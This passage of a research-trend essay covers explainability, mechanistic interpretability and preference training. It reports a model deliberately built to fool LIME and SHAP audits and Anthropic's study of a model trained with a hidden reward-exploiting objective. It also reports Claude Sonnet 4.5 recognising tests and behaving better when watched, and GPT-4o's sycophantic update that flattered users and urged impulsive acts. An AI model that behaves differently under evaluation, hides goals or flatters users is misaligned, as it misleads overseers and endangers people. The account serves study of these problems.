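The AI Index's count of transparency and explainability papers more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2023 and has barely grown since. Reuel also gives figures for each conference up to 2024, which make the plateau look less certain:

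| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six conferences | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| NeurIPS | 39 | 54 | 63 | 89 | 183 | 83 | – |
| The other five | 50 | 80 | 126 | 142 | 210 | 272 | – |

The total grew by only 3% from 2023 to 2025, which in a field growing by 30% a year would mean that the topic's share fell by about 40%. This estimate may be unreliable because the 2023 total was raised by NeurIPS, where the count doubled that year and then fell back. The NeurIPS count of privacy papers also rose from 48 to 160 and then fell to 71. Two unrelated topics are unlikely to have risen and fallen so sharply together, so the 2023 figures may contain an error or reflect an unusual way of selecting papers.

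If the NeurIPS count for 2023 had been midway between the 2022 and 2024 counts, that year's total would have been 296. The total would then have grown about 17% a year to 2025, and the topic's share would have fallen by about a fifth. The slowdown is probably real, but it is much milder than it appears in the raw series.

Counts from databases that include application journals look very different. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "explainable artificial intelligence". Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, used the same database to follow one medical speciality, leaving out conference papers:

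| Collection | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI conferences | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Web of Science, all subjects | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | – |
| Journal papers on medical ultrasound | 37 | 35 | 50 | 157 |

The Web of Science count rose by 54% in 2024, the year the conference count fell. The ultrasound count tripled in 2025, and Shi and colleagues had found 167 papers dated 2026 by early July. Explainability seems to have spread from the people who invent methods to the people who apply them, several years after it grew rapidly at the conferences.

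Some of the growth under the name "explainable" could be relabelling. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that papers on "explainable" machine learning have outnumbered those on "interpretable" machine learning in the Scopus database since 2022, although "interpretable" is the older term. Relabelling cannot explain all of the growth, because the older term has kept growing too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 4 papers on interpretable machine learning from 2014 and 960 from 2024.

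Other bibliometric studies that appear to show a peak are weak evidence of one. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy et al., 2026) finds that output was highest in 2023 and 2024, and attributes the drop in 2025 to incomplete indexing. Its 1,521 documents average 123 citations each, so the sample evidently favours highly cited papers, and new papers have not had time to accumulate citations.

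In *Research trends and ethical perspectives on explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, Fındık (2026) counted about 90 papers in the peak year of 2023 and fitted an S-shaped curve that forecasts a new peak around 2028. The search required a term for AI and a term such as "bias" or "privacy", but not a mention of explanation. One of the most-cited results is a study of ExxonMobil's statements on climate change. The forecast is also inconsistent. On a standard S-curve, yearly output peaks when the running total reaches half its ceiling, and Fındık dates that point to 2023 or 2024, not 2028. Half of the predicted ceiling of 1,640 papers is 820, but the search had found only 433.

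The ultrasound papers also show that explanation methods can spread with little evaluation. SHAP was the main method in 48% of the 387 original studies that Shi and colleagues examined in detail. Only 17 of the 387 (4%) reported any evaluation of the explanations, such as asking doctors to assess them or checking that they were stable. The reviewers mostly read abstracts and other database records, so they will have missed some evaluations, but such evaluations were probably still rare.

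*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a review of models for predicting deaths from sepsis, found explanations in 64 studies, but few of those studies connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. In these areas, a SHAP chart seems to have become a routine figure in prediction papers. This is a form of absorption, though it has not happened everywhere. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies.

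### Whether the explanations describe the model

By the time SHAP reached the medical journals, machine-learning researchers had already found serious problems with attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any saliency map that depended on that learning should have changed. In a second test, they compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

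Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which produces much crisper pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People had presumably found them convincing because a bird's outline looks like a good reason to label an image as a bird.

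Defenders of saliency maps criticised the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the results depend on the task, since the object may be the only thing in a picture worth highlighting, even for a network that has learned nothing. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that strong signals from the lower layers remain after the upper layers are scrambled, so even a good map should stay partly the same. They also found that a map of pure noise could score well. These are good reasons not to use the tests to rank methods, but a map still can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same regardless of the training.

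SHAP and LIME have a different weakness, because both test the model on artificial records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier for the COMPAS data that decided by race alone when a record looked real and used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations often attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless feature. A company could use the same method to hide discrimination from an auditor.

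The scores can mislead even when nobody has built the model to deceive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP can be no better than guessing at predicting how the output would change if an input changed. Very different models can produce the same scores. The theorem doesn't show how often SHAP fails in this way, and users can't easily tell when it does.

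Attribution methods have helped developers debug models. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to discover that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures in its training data. A developer can test this finding by removing the tag and rerunning the model. For debugging, an explanation only has to suggest an experiment, which is a much lower standard than proving to a patient or a court why a model made its decision.

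Explainability researchers still publish new methods faster than they test them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Most proposed a new method, but relatively few formally defined what they were trying to explain or tested the explanations on people. The pattern was similar in 2025 among the 79 explainability papers (of 2,871 in total) at the computer-vision conference CVPR and the 108 (of 1,978) at ACL. Stanford HAI adds that explainability lacks the standardised data needed to track progress over time. Robustness researchers, by contrast, could see on a leaderboard when progress slowed.

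### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation of a model may not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. When the model used two inputs, people who saw the calculation were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at.

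Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked more than 1,600 people to judge the tone of product reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Seeing the system's answers improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

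In the most realistic test, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Each clinician also saw predictions from an accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. A biased model might diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

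| Help from the model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions | +2.9 points |
| Accurate predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, so an alert reader could have spotted the problem. But showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This matters for safety because catching bad models was one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

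Defenders reply that many of these experiments used explanations that could not have helped. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people relied less on the system's wrong answers. DARPA's programme, whose teams tested their systems on more than 12,000 people, also found that explanations improved performance mainly when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit.

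This reply is convincing, but it is also a large concession. Someone can check a highlighted route through a maze at a glance, but a doctor can't check a diagnosis from a SHAP chart that lists age and blood pressure as the main reasons for it. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with explained predictions than with no help, but no better than with predictions alone.

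Researchers are now testing explanations on clinicians more often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 82 such papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later. For medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 51, 23 of them from 2025. These papers are few compared with the thousands that produce explanations, but they suggest that researchers are taking the criticism seriously.

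In 2019, Cynthia Rudin made the more radical argument that, for important decisions, people should stop explaining complicated models and use simple ones instead. Her paper has more than 8,000 citations by Shrinivasa and colleagues' count. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS does, and anyone can read it. Rudin's advice works well for many tables of data but helps little with large language models, because nobody knows how to write a useful chatbot as a short list of rules.

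### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these large models directly, trying to work out the computations inside them much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the field's basic units as features, which are concepts the network represents internally, and circuits, which are groups of connected features that perform a task. In an image classifier, for instance, a feature that detects curves may feed into others that detect more complicated shapes.

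Researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening in it, for example with activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the model's internal activity from the first sentence, then run the second sentence again with part of that activity copied in. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied part carries information about the landmark. By repeating this for many parts of the network, they can trace where the model stores the information and how it moves. A saliency map cannot show this because it covers only the inputs.

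The main obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which became the leading remedy around 2023, try to separate them. They rewrite a layer's activity h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, by choosing features d_j and amounts a_j that minimise

‖h − Σ_j a_j·d_j‖² + λ·Σ_j |a_j|.

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the activity, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models this way. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to output claims that it was the bridge.

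### A new community with some old methods

Mechanistic interpretability started largely as a separate wave. Its pioneers worked on image classifiers around 2020 and published much of their early research on blogs and forums, while academics who studied language models were developing their own methods. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, when the newcomers reached academic conferences, many language-model researchers accused them of rediscovering known techniques. The newcomers replied that describing mechanisms in detail gave deeper insight.

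Both were partly right. Researchers can use activation patching to answer questions that they cannot answer with LIME or SHAP, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) excludes surface-level explanations and methods that perturb a black box. But probing, which trains a small classifier to find information in a network's internal activity, was common long before anyone called it mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic. They place all of mechanistic interpretability within explainable AI because it has the same general aim.

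This uncertainty about the label makes the area's papers hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search for "mechanistic interpretability" found only 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, but the database does not cover blogs and the search misses relevant papers that don't use the term. At the five large conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban study, the count reached 100 in 2025, 3.7 times the previous year's. They think it could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

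That growth may hide a decline in older kinds of explainability research. The AI Index searches for "interpretability", so its total probably includes many of these papers. If it included all of them, the rest of the category would have fallen from about 328 papers in 2024 to 305 in 2025. The fall would be smaller if some of the 100 papers appeared at conferences that the index doesn't cover, but the newer topic could still account for all of the category's growth that year.

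Du and colleagues, on the other hand, placed mechanistic interpretability on a "stable" plateau in 2026, but the two studies are compatible. Plateau is their category for topics that fit none of their other definitions, and a topic can qualify only if its recent share is at least 65% of its share in its best month. They also measure a topic's share of papers rather than its number of papers. The total number of papers in their feed rose from 259 in May 2023 to 923 in October 2025, so a topic with a constant share would have more than tripled its count.

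### The laboratories' debate over safety

Mechanistic interpretability is attractive for safety because it might reveal a model's real reasons even when the model's own explanation is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and then explain its method. Its explanation was the standard school method of carrying the one, but internally one pathway had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. That discrepancy is harmless, but the same technique could in principle expose a dangerous goal hidden in a model. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

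Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But a month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had tested whether they could help detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data, and found that linear probes, which are among the simplest tools available, did better.

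The result is a reason for caution about one use of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't rule out others. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and asking four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders helped. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success.

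Some of the old problems have also come back. In a 2025 study that closely resembles the sanity checks of 2018, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. By a standard automatic measure, the resulting features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, cites Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who found that scores for how well a circuit explains a model depend heavily on small choices in the test. This time, though, the criticism came within a few years of the methods, largely from people who use them.

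In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change of direction for DeepMind's interpretability team. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and choose problems where it could measure whether its work helped. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days that full understanding was still worth pursuing, because methods built for today's problems may not work on very different future systems. Gao and colleagues had recently trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than in comparable ordinary models. Models with these smaller circuits are much easier to understand but far less efficient to train, so it is unclear whether the approach can scale to the models that cause most concern.

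There is already some evidence that looking inside a model can change a safety assessment. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found features inside the model associated with recognising a test. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its ordinary test results had made it look somewhat safer than it was. None of the saliency or SHAP studies described above offers a comparable result for a large language model. Explainability has therefore regained some of its relevance to safety, but through mostly new methods for a different kind of system.

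The most practical use so far relies on probes, one of the older methods. In January 2026 Kramár, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind described probes that monitor Gemini's internal activity for signs that someone is using it for cyberattacks. Earlier designs had failed on long conversations, so the researchers changed how the probes combine information from different parts of the text. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in its products. Such probes need little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model performs anyway. But they detect only the kinds of misuse their designers anticipated, and can't find the unknown goals that more ambitious researchers hope to uncover.

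## Preference alignment since 2022

Preference-alignment researchers change how a model behaves, rather than studying what it has learned as explainability researchers do. Their method is older than the wave it started. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to experiments in which people watched a software agent and scored its actions. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to compare two clips of an agent's behavior. In 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed using reward models to study alignment in general, and in 2019 OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models.

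Other researchers were already training text generators by reinforcement learning. According to Gehrmann's *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), from about 2016 they rewarded a translation or summary for sharing words with a human-written one. The models learned to produce clumsy sentences that contained the right words. For its 2020 work on summarization, OpenAI instead used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries.

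InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in 2022, established a standard three-step recipe. The first step is instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. The other two steps follow the 2017 experiment, but with written answers instead of clips. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

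ChatGPT made the recipe famous, but few outside groups could copy it. Lambert recalls that many people in 2023 believed instruction tuning was enough, and that this belief lasted longest among open-source developers, who could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let r(x, a) be the reward for answer a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₂ is

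P(a₁ ≻ a₂ | x) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

Once the reward model fits the comparisons, RLHF looks for the language model π that maximises

E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π₀ is a copy of the model saved before this stage of training. The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

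RLHF searches for this model by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the search by starting from the known form of its solution, in which the ideal model's probability for an answer is proportional to π₀(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward as β · ln(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model. For a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, the DPO loss is

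L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(a⁺ | x)/π₀(a⁺ | x)) − ln(π(a⁻ | x)/π₀(a⁻ | x)) ] ).

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer with probability 2% and the rejected one with probability 4%, and β is 0.5. Before training, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the probabilities are 4% and 2%. The bracket is then ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and half of that is 0.69. Since σ(0.69) is about 0.67, the loss has fallen to −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios.

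Relying on ratios is also a weakness. If training had cut both probabilities tenfold, to 0.4% and 0.2%, the loss would still be 0.41, although the model would almost never give the preferred answer. The lost probability would go to answers that nobody had rated. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that this happens in practice when DPO runs for too long, and several later variants are designed to prevent it.

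### A topic that universities could afford

With the usual algorithm, RLHF keeps four networks in memory: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. It also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the language model and the reference model, and it learns from a fixed file of comparisons. A university group can download such a file instead of paying people to make one.

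DPO took several months to catch on. Rafailov and colleagues posted it in May 2023, but according to Lambert it produced no clearly influential models until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller updates at each step). Two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then showed that it worked. Lambert helped build both, so his account is first-hand but may overstate their importance.

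Lambert describes what followed as "never-ending variants on the algorithm". A good example is HyPO, which appears in Paper Notes' *Alignment & RLHF*, a collection of summaries of ICLR 2026 papers. In about 45% of comparisons, the reference model favours the rejected answer, as in the example above. DPO then credits the new model for overcoming that bias and weakens the training signal too early. HyPO changes one line of code to treat the reference model as neutral in such cases. In the example, this raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.53, so the training signal stays stronger. Its designers report a 41% relative improvement over DPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers.

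A study like this needs only a public dataset, a public model and a small change to a formula, which makes it well suited to the kind of bandwagon research that language-processing researchers described to Gururaja and colleagues. The gains these studies report can be real, but they may also reflect the biases of the judge on benchmarks like AlpacaEval, including a bias toward long answers.

The fixed file also limits how well DPO can work, because it contains answers from an earlier model. Under simplifying assumptions, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 can take about 100 times as many comparisons with a fixed file, but only about twice as many when fresh comparisons are collected as the model improves. Fresh comparisons require a judge that is always available, usually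 another language model, and repeated training on one judge's opinions can teach the model that judge's quirks.

### Piecing together the publication curve

Preference alignment seems to have no yearly series like the AI Index's for fairness, so its trend has to be inferred from partial evidence. Surveys are the earliest sign of a crowded topic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed DPO's variants, theory, datasets and applications only 17 months after DPO's release. Five months later, a second survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), sorted the variants by whether they changed the data, the learning framework, the constraint or the properties of the model.

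Gehrmann searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase "Reward Model" and found rapid growth into 2025, though the count includes papers that mention the phrase only in passing. The count for "Evaluation Metric" fell in 2024 and again in 2025, even though designing evaluation metrics is a very similar problem to designing reward models. The 2025 fall may only reflect an incomplete year.

This separation shows how quickly researchers in a new wave can stop drawing on older work. Gehrmann found that citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total. A small metric from 2022 agreed with people 86% of the time on one set of difficult English-to-Chinese translation comparisons, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model, agreed 80% of the time. The paper that introduced this test called for more sophisticated methods but had not tried any existing translation metric.

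Conference statistics are more recent but rarely separate preference alignment from the rest of reinforcement learning. Khanbayov and Kurban count a family of related keywords. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* and *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* count the exact keywords that authors chose, and PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorts posters into broad, overlapping groups:

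| Conference | What the source counted | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | Reinforcement-learning keywords | 326 | 8.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | Reinforcement-learning keywords | 505 | 9.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025, mostly accepted | "Reinforcement learning" alone | 277 | 5.0% |
| ICLR 2026, apparently all submissions | "Reinforcement learning" alone | 1,200 | 6.1% |
| ICLR 2026, posters | Reinforcement learning or RLHF | 920 | 17.0% |

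The jump to 17% in the last row is probably due largely to PIRA Blog's broader grouping, so it does not show that the share doubled in a year. But ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 papers, 45% more than the year before, so a topic's count had to grow by 45% just to keep its share.

None of the eight most common keywords in Paper Copilot's lists for either conference refers to preferences or RLHF. The eighth most common at NeurIPS appeared on 65 papers, so no single preference keyword appeared on more than about 1.2% of the papers there. The whole topic could account for several times that share, because authors divide it among "RLHF", "DPO", "reward models", "alignment" and other terms.

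There is even less evidence for ICML. Khanbayov and Kurban note new reinforcement-learning topics there and suggest that work on language-model alignment and reasoning caused a second wave of reinforcement-learning research, but they give no separate figures for it.

Only Du and colleagues track the relevant method names over time. In their collection, RLHF appeared in about 25% of reinforcement-learning papers in mid-2024, and GRPO in about 65% by early 2025. Among papers on language models, RLHF and DPO also declined, while GRPO, RLVR and chain-of-thought (in which a model writes out intermediate steps) became more common.

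The collection consists of 13,388 papers that attracted attention from Hugging Face users, so it may show a change in readers' interests before any change in what researchers publish. RLHF's 25% share also probably represents fewer than ten papers a month, because reinforcement-learning papers averaged about 36 a month over the whole period and were rarer before the surge. The number of RLHF papers may even have risen as their share fell, because the total number of reinforcement-learning papers was growing quickly.

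### Work that continued in 2026

Preference research continues, and several of the ICLR 2026 papers in Paper Notes' collection apply it outside ordinary chatbots. Dual-IPO, a text-to-video method, repeatedly improves a reward model and a video model together. The paper reports that a model with 2 billion parameters outperformed one with 5 billion. Another paper trains a model to translate film subtitles more vividly. ICLR's *Downloads 2026* also lists a workshop on preference-aligned diffusion models and related methods, which generate images among other things.

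Another active area is personalised reward models, which try to infer each user's tastes from a few choices instead of learning one set of tastes for everybody. An earlier method often ignored the information about the user. According to Paper Notes, a new method called SPL fixed this and raised accuracy from 57% to 64% with one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50%.

The method has also spread to other disciplines. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers experiments in which people teach robots tasks such as navigation and handling objects. Statisticians have taken up the topic too. A survey written for them, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cites papers from that year in *Operations Research* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

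These examples show how widely the work has spread, but not how much of it there is. Some also reflect earlier interest, because journals and conferences publish months or years after the work begins. Still, the pattern resembles the later history of explainability, which spread to applied fields as its growth slowed at the main AI conferences.

### From human preferences to automatic checks

RLVR keeps the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF but takes the reward from a program that checks answers. The prompts are therefore ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the program scores them, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the successful answers more likely. RLVR doesn't require anyone to compare answers or train a reward model.

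GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i receives reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of four answers is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

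A checker is usually harder to exploit than a reward model, although one with weak tests can still reward bad code. The main limitation of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is that many tasks have no checker. For example, a program can't verify that a letter of condolence is kind or that a refusal was reasonable. RLVR can therefore make a model much better at mathematics, where answers can be checked, without teaching it anything about which requests it should turn down.

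The boundary between checks and judgements is becoming less clear. Developers increasingly use rubrics, in which people or models write a list of criteria for each prompt and a language model scores answers against it. This resembles a check, but the reward still depends on a judgement about what makes a good answer.

GRPO can also use a human-preference reward model, so its rise alone does not show that researchers abandoned preferences. For example, one ICLR 2026 paper in Paper Notes' collection uses GRPO as a baseline for ordinary RLHF. Du and colleagues' figures therefore combine a change of algorithm with a change of goal. The rise of RLVR in the same data is better evidence that the goal changed.

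### Replacement or absorption

On one reading, RLVR has replaced preference training as the topic researchers care about. Lambert, who works on both, writes that RLVR and reasoning are now the main areas of innovation, and that these methods are changing much faster than RLHF. They also raise new questions to publish on, such as whether RLVR expands or narrows what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* cites seven studies suggesting that it expands this range and ten suggesting that it narrows it.

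The other reading is that preference training has been absorbed into standard model development. In early 2023, people used "RLHF" for almost everything that developers did to a language model after pretraining. Lambert now describes it as one of three stages, between instruction tuning and RLVR, and says that since late 2023 developers have needed some form of preference tuning to release a good model. DeepSeek's R1, which popularised RLVR in 2025, also used preference reward models for general requests in a later training stage. A paper about a new model could therefore leave preference training out of its title, abstract and keywords even if the model was trained with it.

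If RLVR had replaced preference training, developers would have stopped doing preference training, and there is little sign that they have. Absorption describes practice better, while replacement is partly right about the topics of new research papers. However, most of the evidence for absorption comes from developers, and companies publish few details of how they train their best models. Lambert's book is also a sign that the field has matured. A publisher printed it in July 2026, and he describes it as capturing the "first stable literature" on RLHF.

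Lower costs may keep more academics in preference research than fashion alone would. Lambert reports that single experiments on scaling up reinforcement learning can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 to $200,000 at $2 an hour. Small RLVR experiments cost far less, but a modest DPO study still needs less equipment.

### How much of alignment research is about preferences?

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that "general alignment" made up 82.9% of alignment publications in 2025. They define it as methods such as RLHF and DPO that reduce many values to a single score. They also report that the four kinds of alignment research they distinguish were fairly evenly balanced in 2022.

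The search terms do not support such a strong conclusion. The general category counts any Google Scholar result that matches "LLM" or "Large Language Model" together with "Instruction Tuning", "RLHF", "Constitutional AI" or one of several similar terms. Instruction tuning does not use preferences, and a medical paper can match if it has one sentence on how developers trained its chatbot. The other three categories rely partly on much rarer phrases, such as "Democratic Fine-tuning" and "Dynamic Arbitration".

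The percentage also covers only those four searches. None includes a term for interpretability, AI control or detecting deception, so the total omits a large part of alignment research. The 2025 figure includes only publications that Google Scholar had indexed by January. The figure is best read as evidence that RLHF and instruction tuning had become standard vocabulary in papers about language models by early 2025.

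Bao and colleagues argue that a single score lets a very helpful answer make up for a serious breach of safety or privacy, and that an average over many users hides disagreement between them. They wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicts, disagreements or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty in the way they wanted, for example by asking whether a user had permission to test a computer system. They chose the prompts to be awkward, so the result does not show how often models fail in ordinary use, but their main argument does not depend on that percentage.

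### When people disagree

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) also study the problem with averaging mathematically in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They ask whether preference training gives users what they want on average, even if that is the only goal. They assume that each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number s (β in the paper) measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. With s = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

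A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the trained model's answers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the achievable value.

A small example shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.4 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. With s = 5, A wins about 53% of comparisons, so a reward model ranks it higher. But A is worth only 0.24 on average and B is worth 0.40, so the distortion is about 1.7. The error arises because the comparisons record which answer each user prefers, but not that B's supporters care much more.

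Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about s/2, or 2.5 in this example. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded for giving answers that people prefer to the other's. RLHF and DPO have a worst-case distortion of at least about s. If the trained model must also stay close to the reference model, as it normally does, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, or without limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

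These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, and they don't show that real chatbots serve people badly. Average satisfaction is also different from safety, since most users could be happy with an answer that harms someone else. But the result does rule out the assumption that enough comparisons will eventually make RLHF satisfy a varied population. Personalisation could avoid some of the averaging, but a model that learns each user's tastes may also learn to tell them what they want to hear.

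### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this posed risks to mental health and that people might rely on the model too much emotionally. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

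The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said in a post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that such data is often useful, but that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory feature strengthened the effect.

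OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people approve of flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a model that flatters them.

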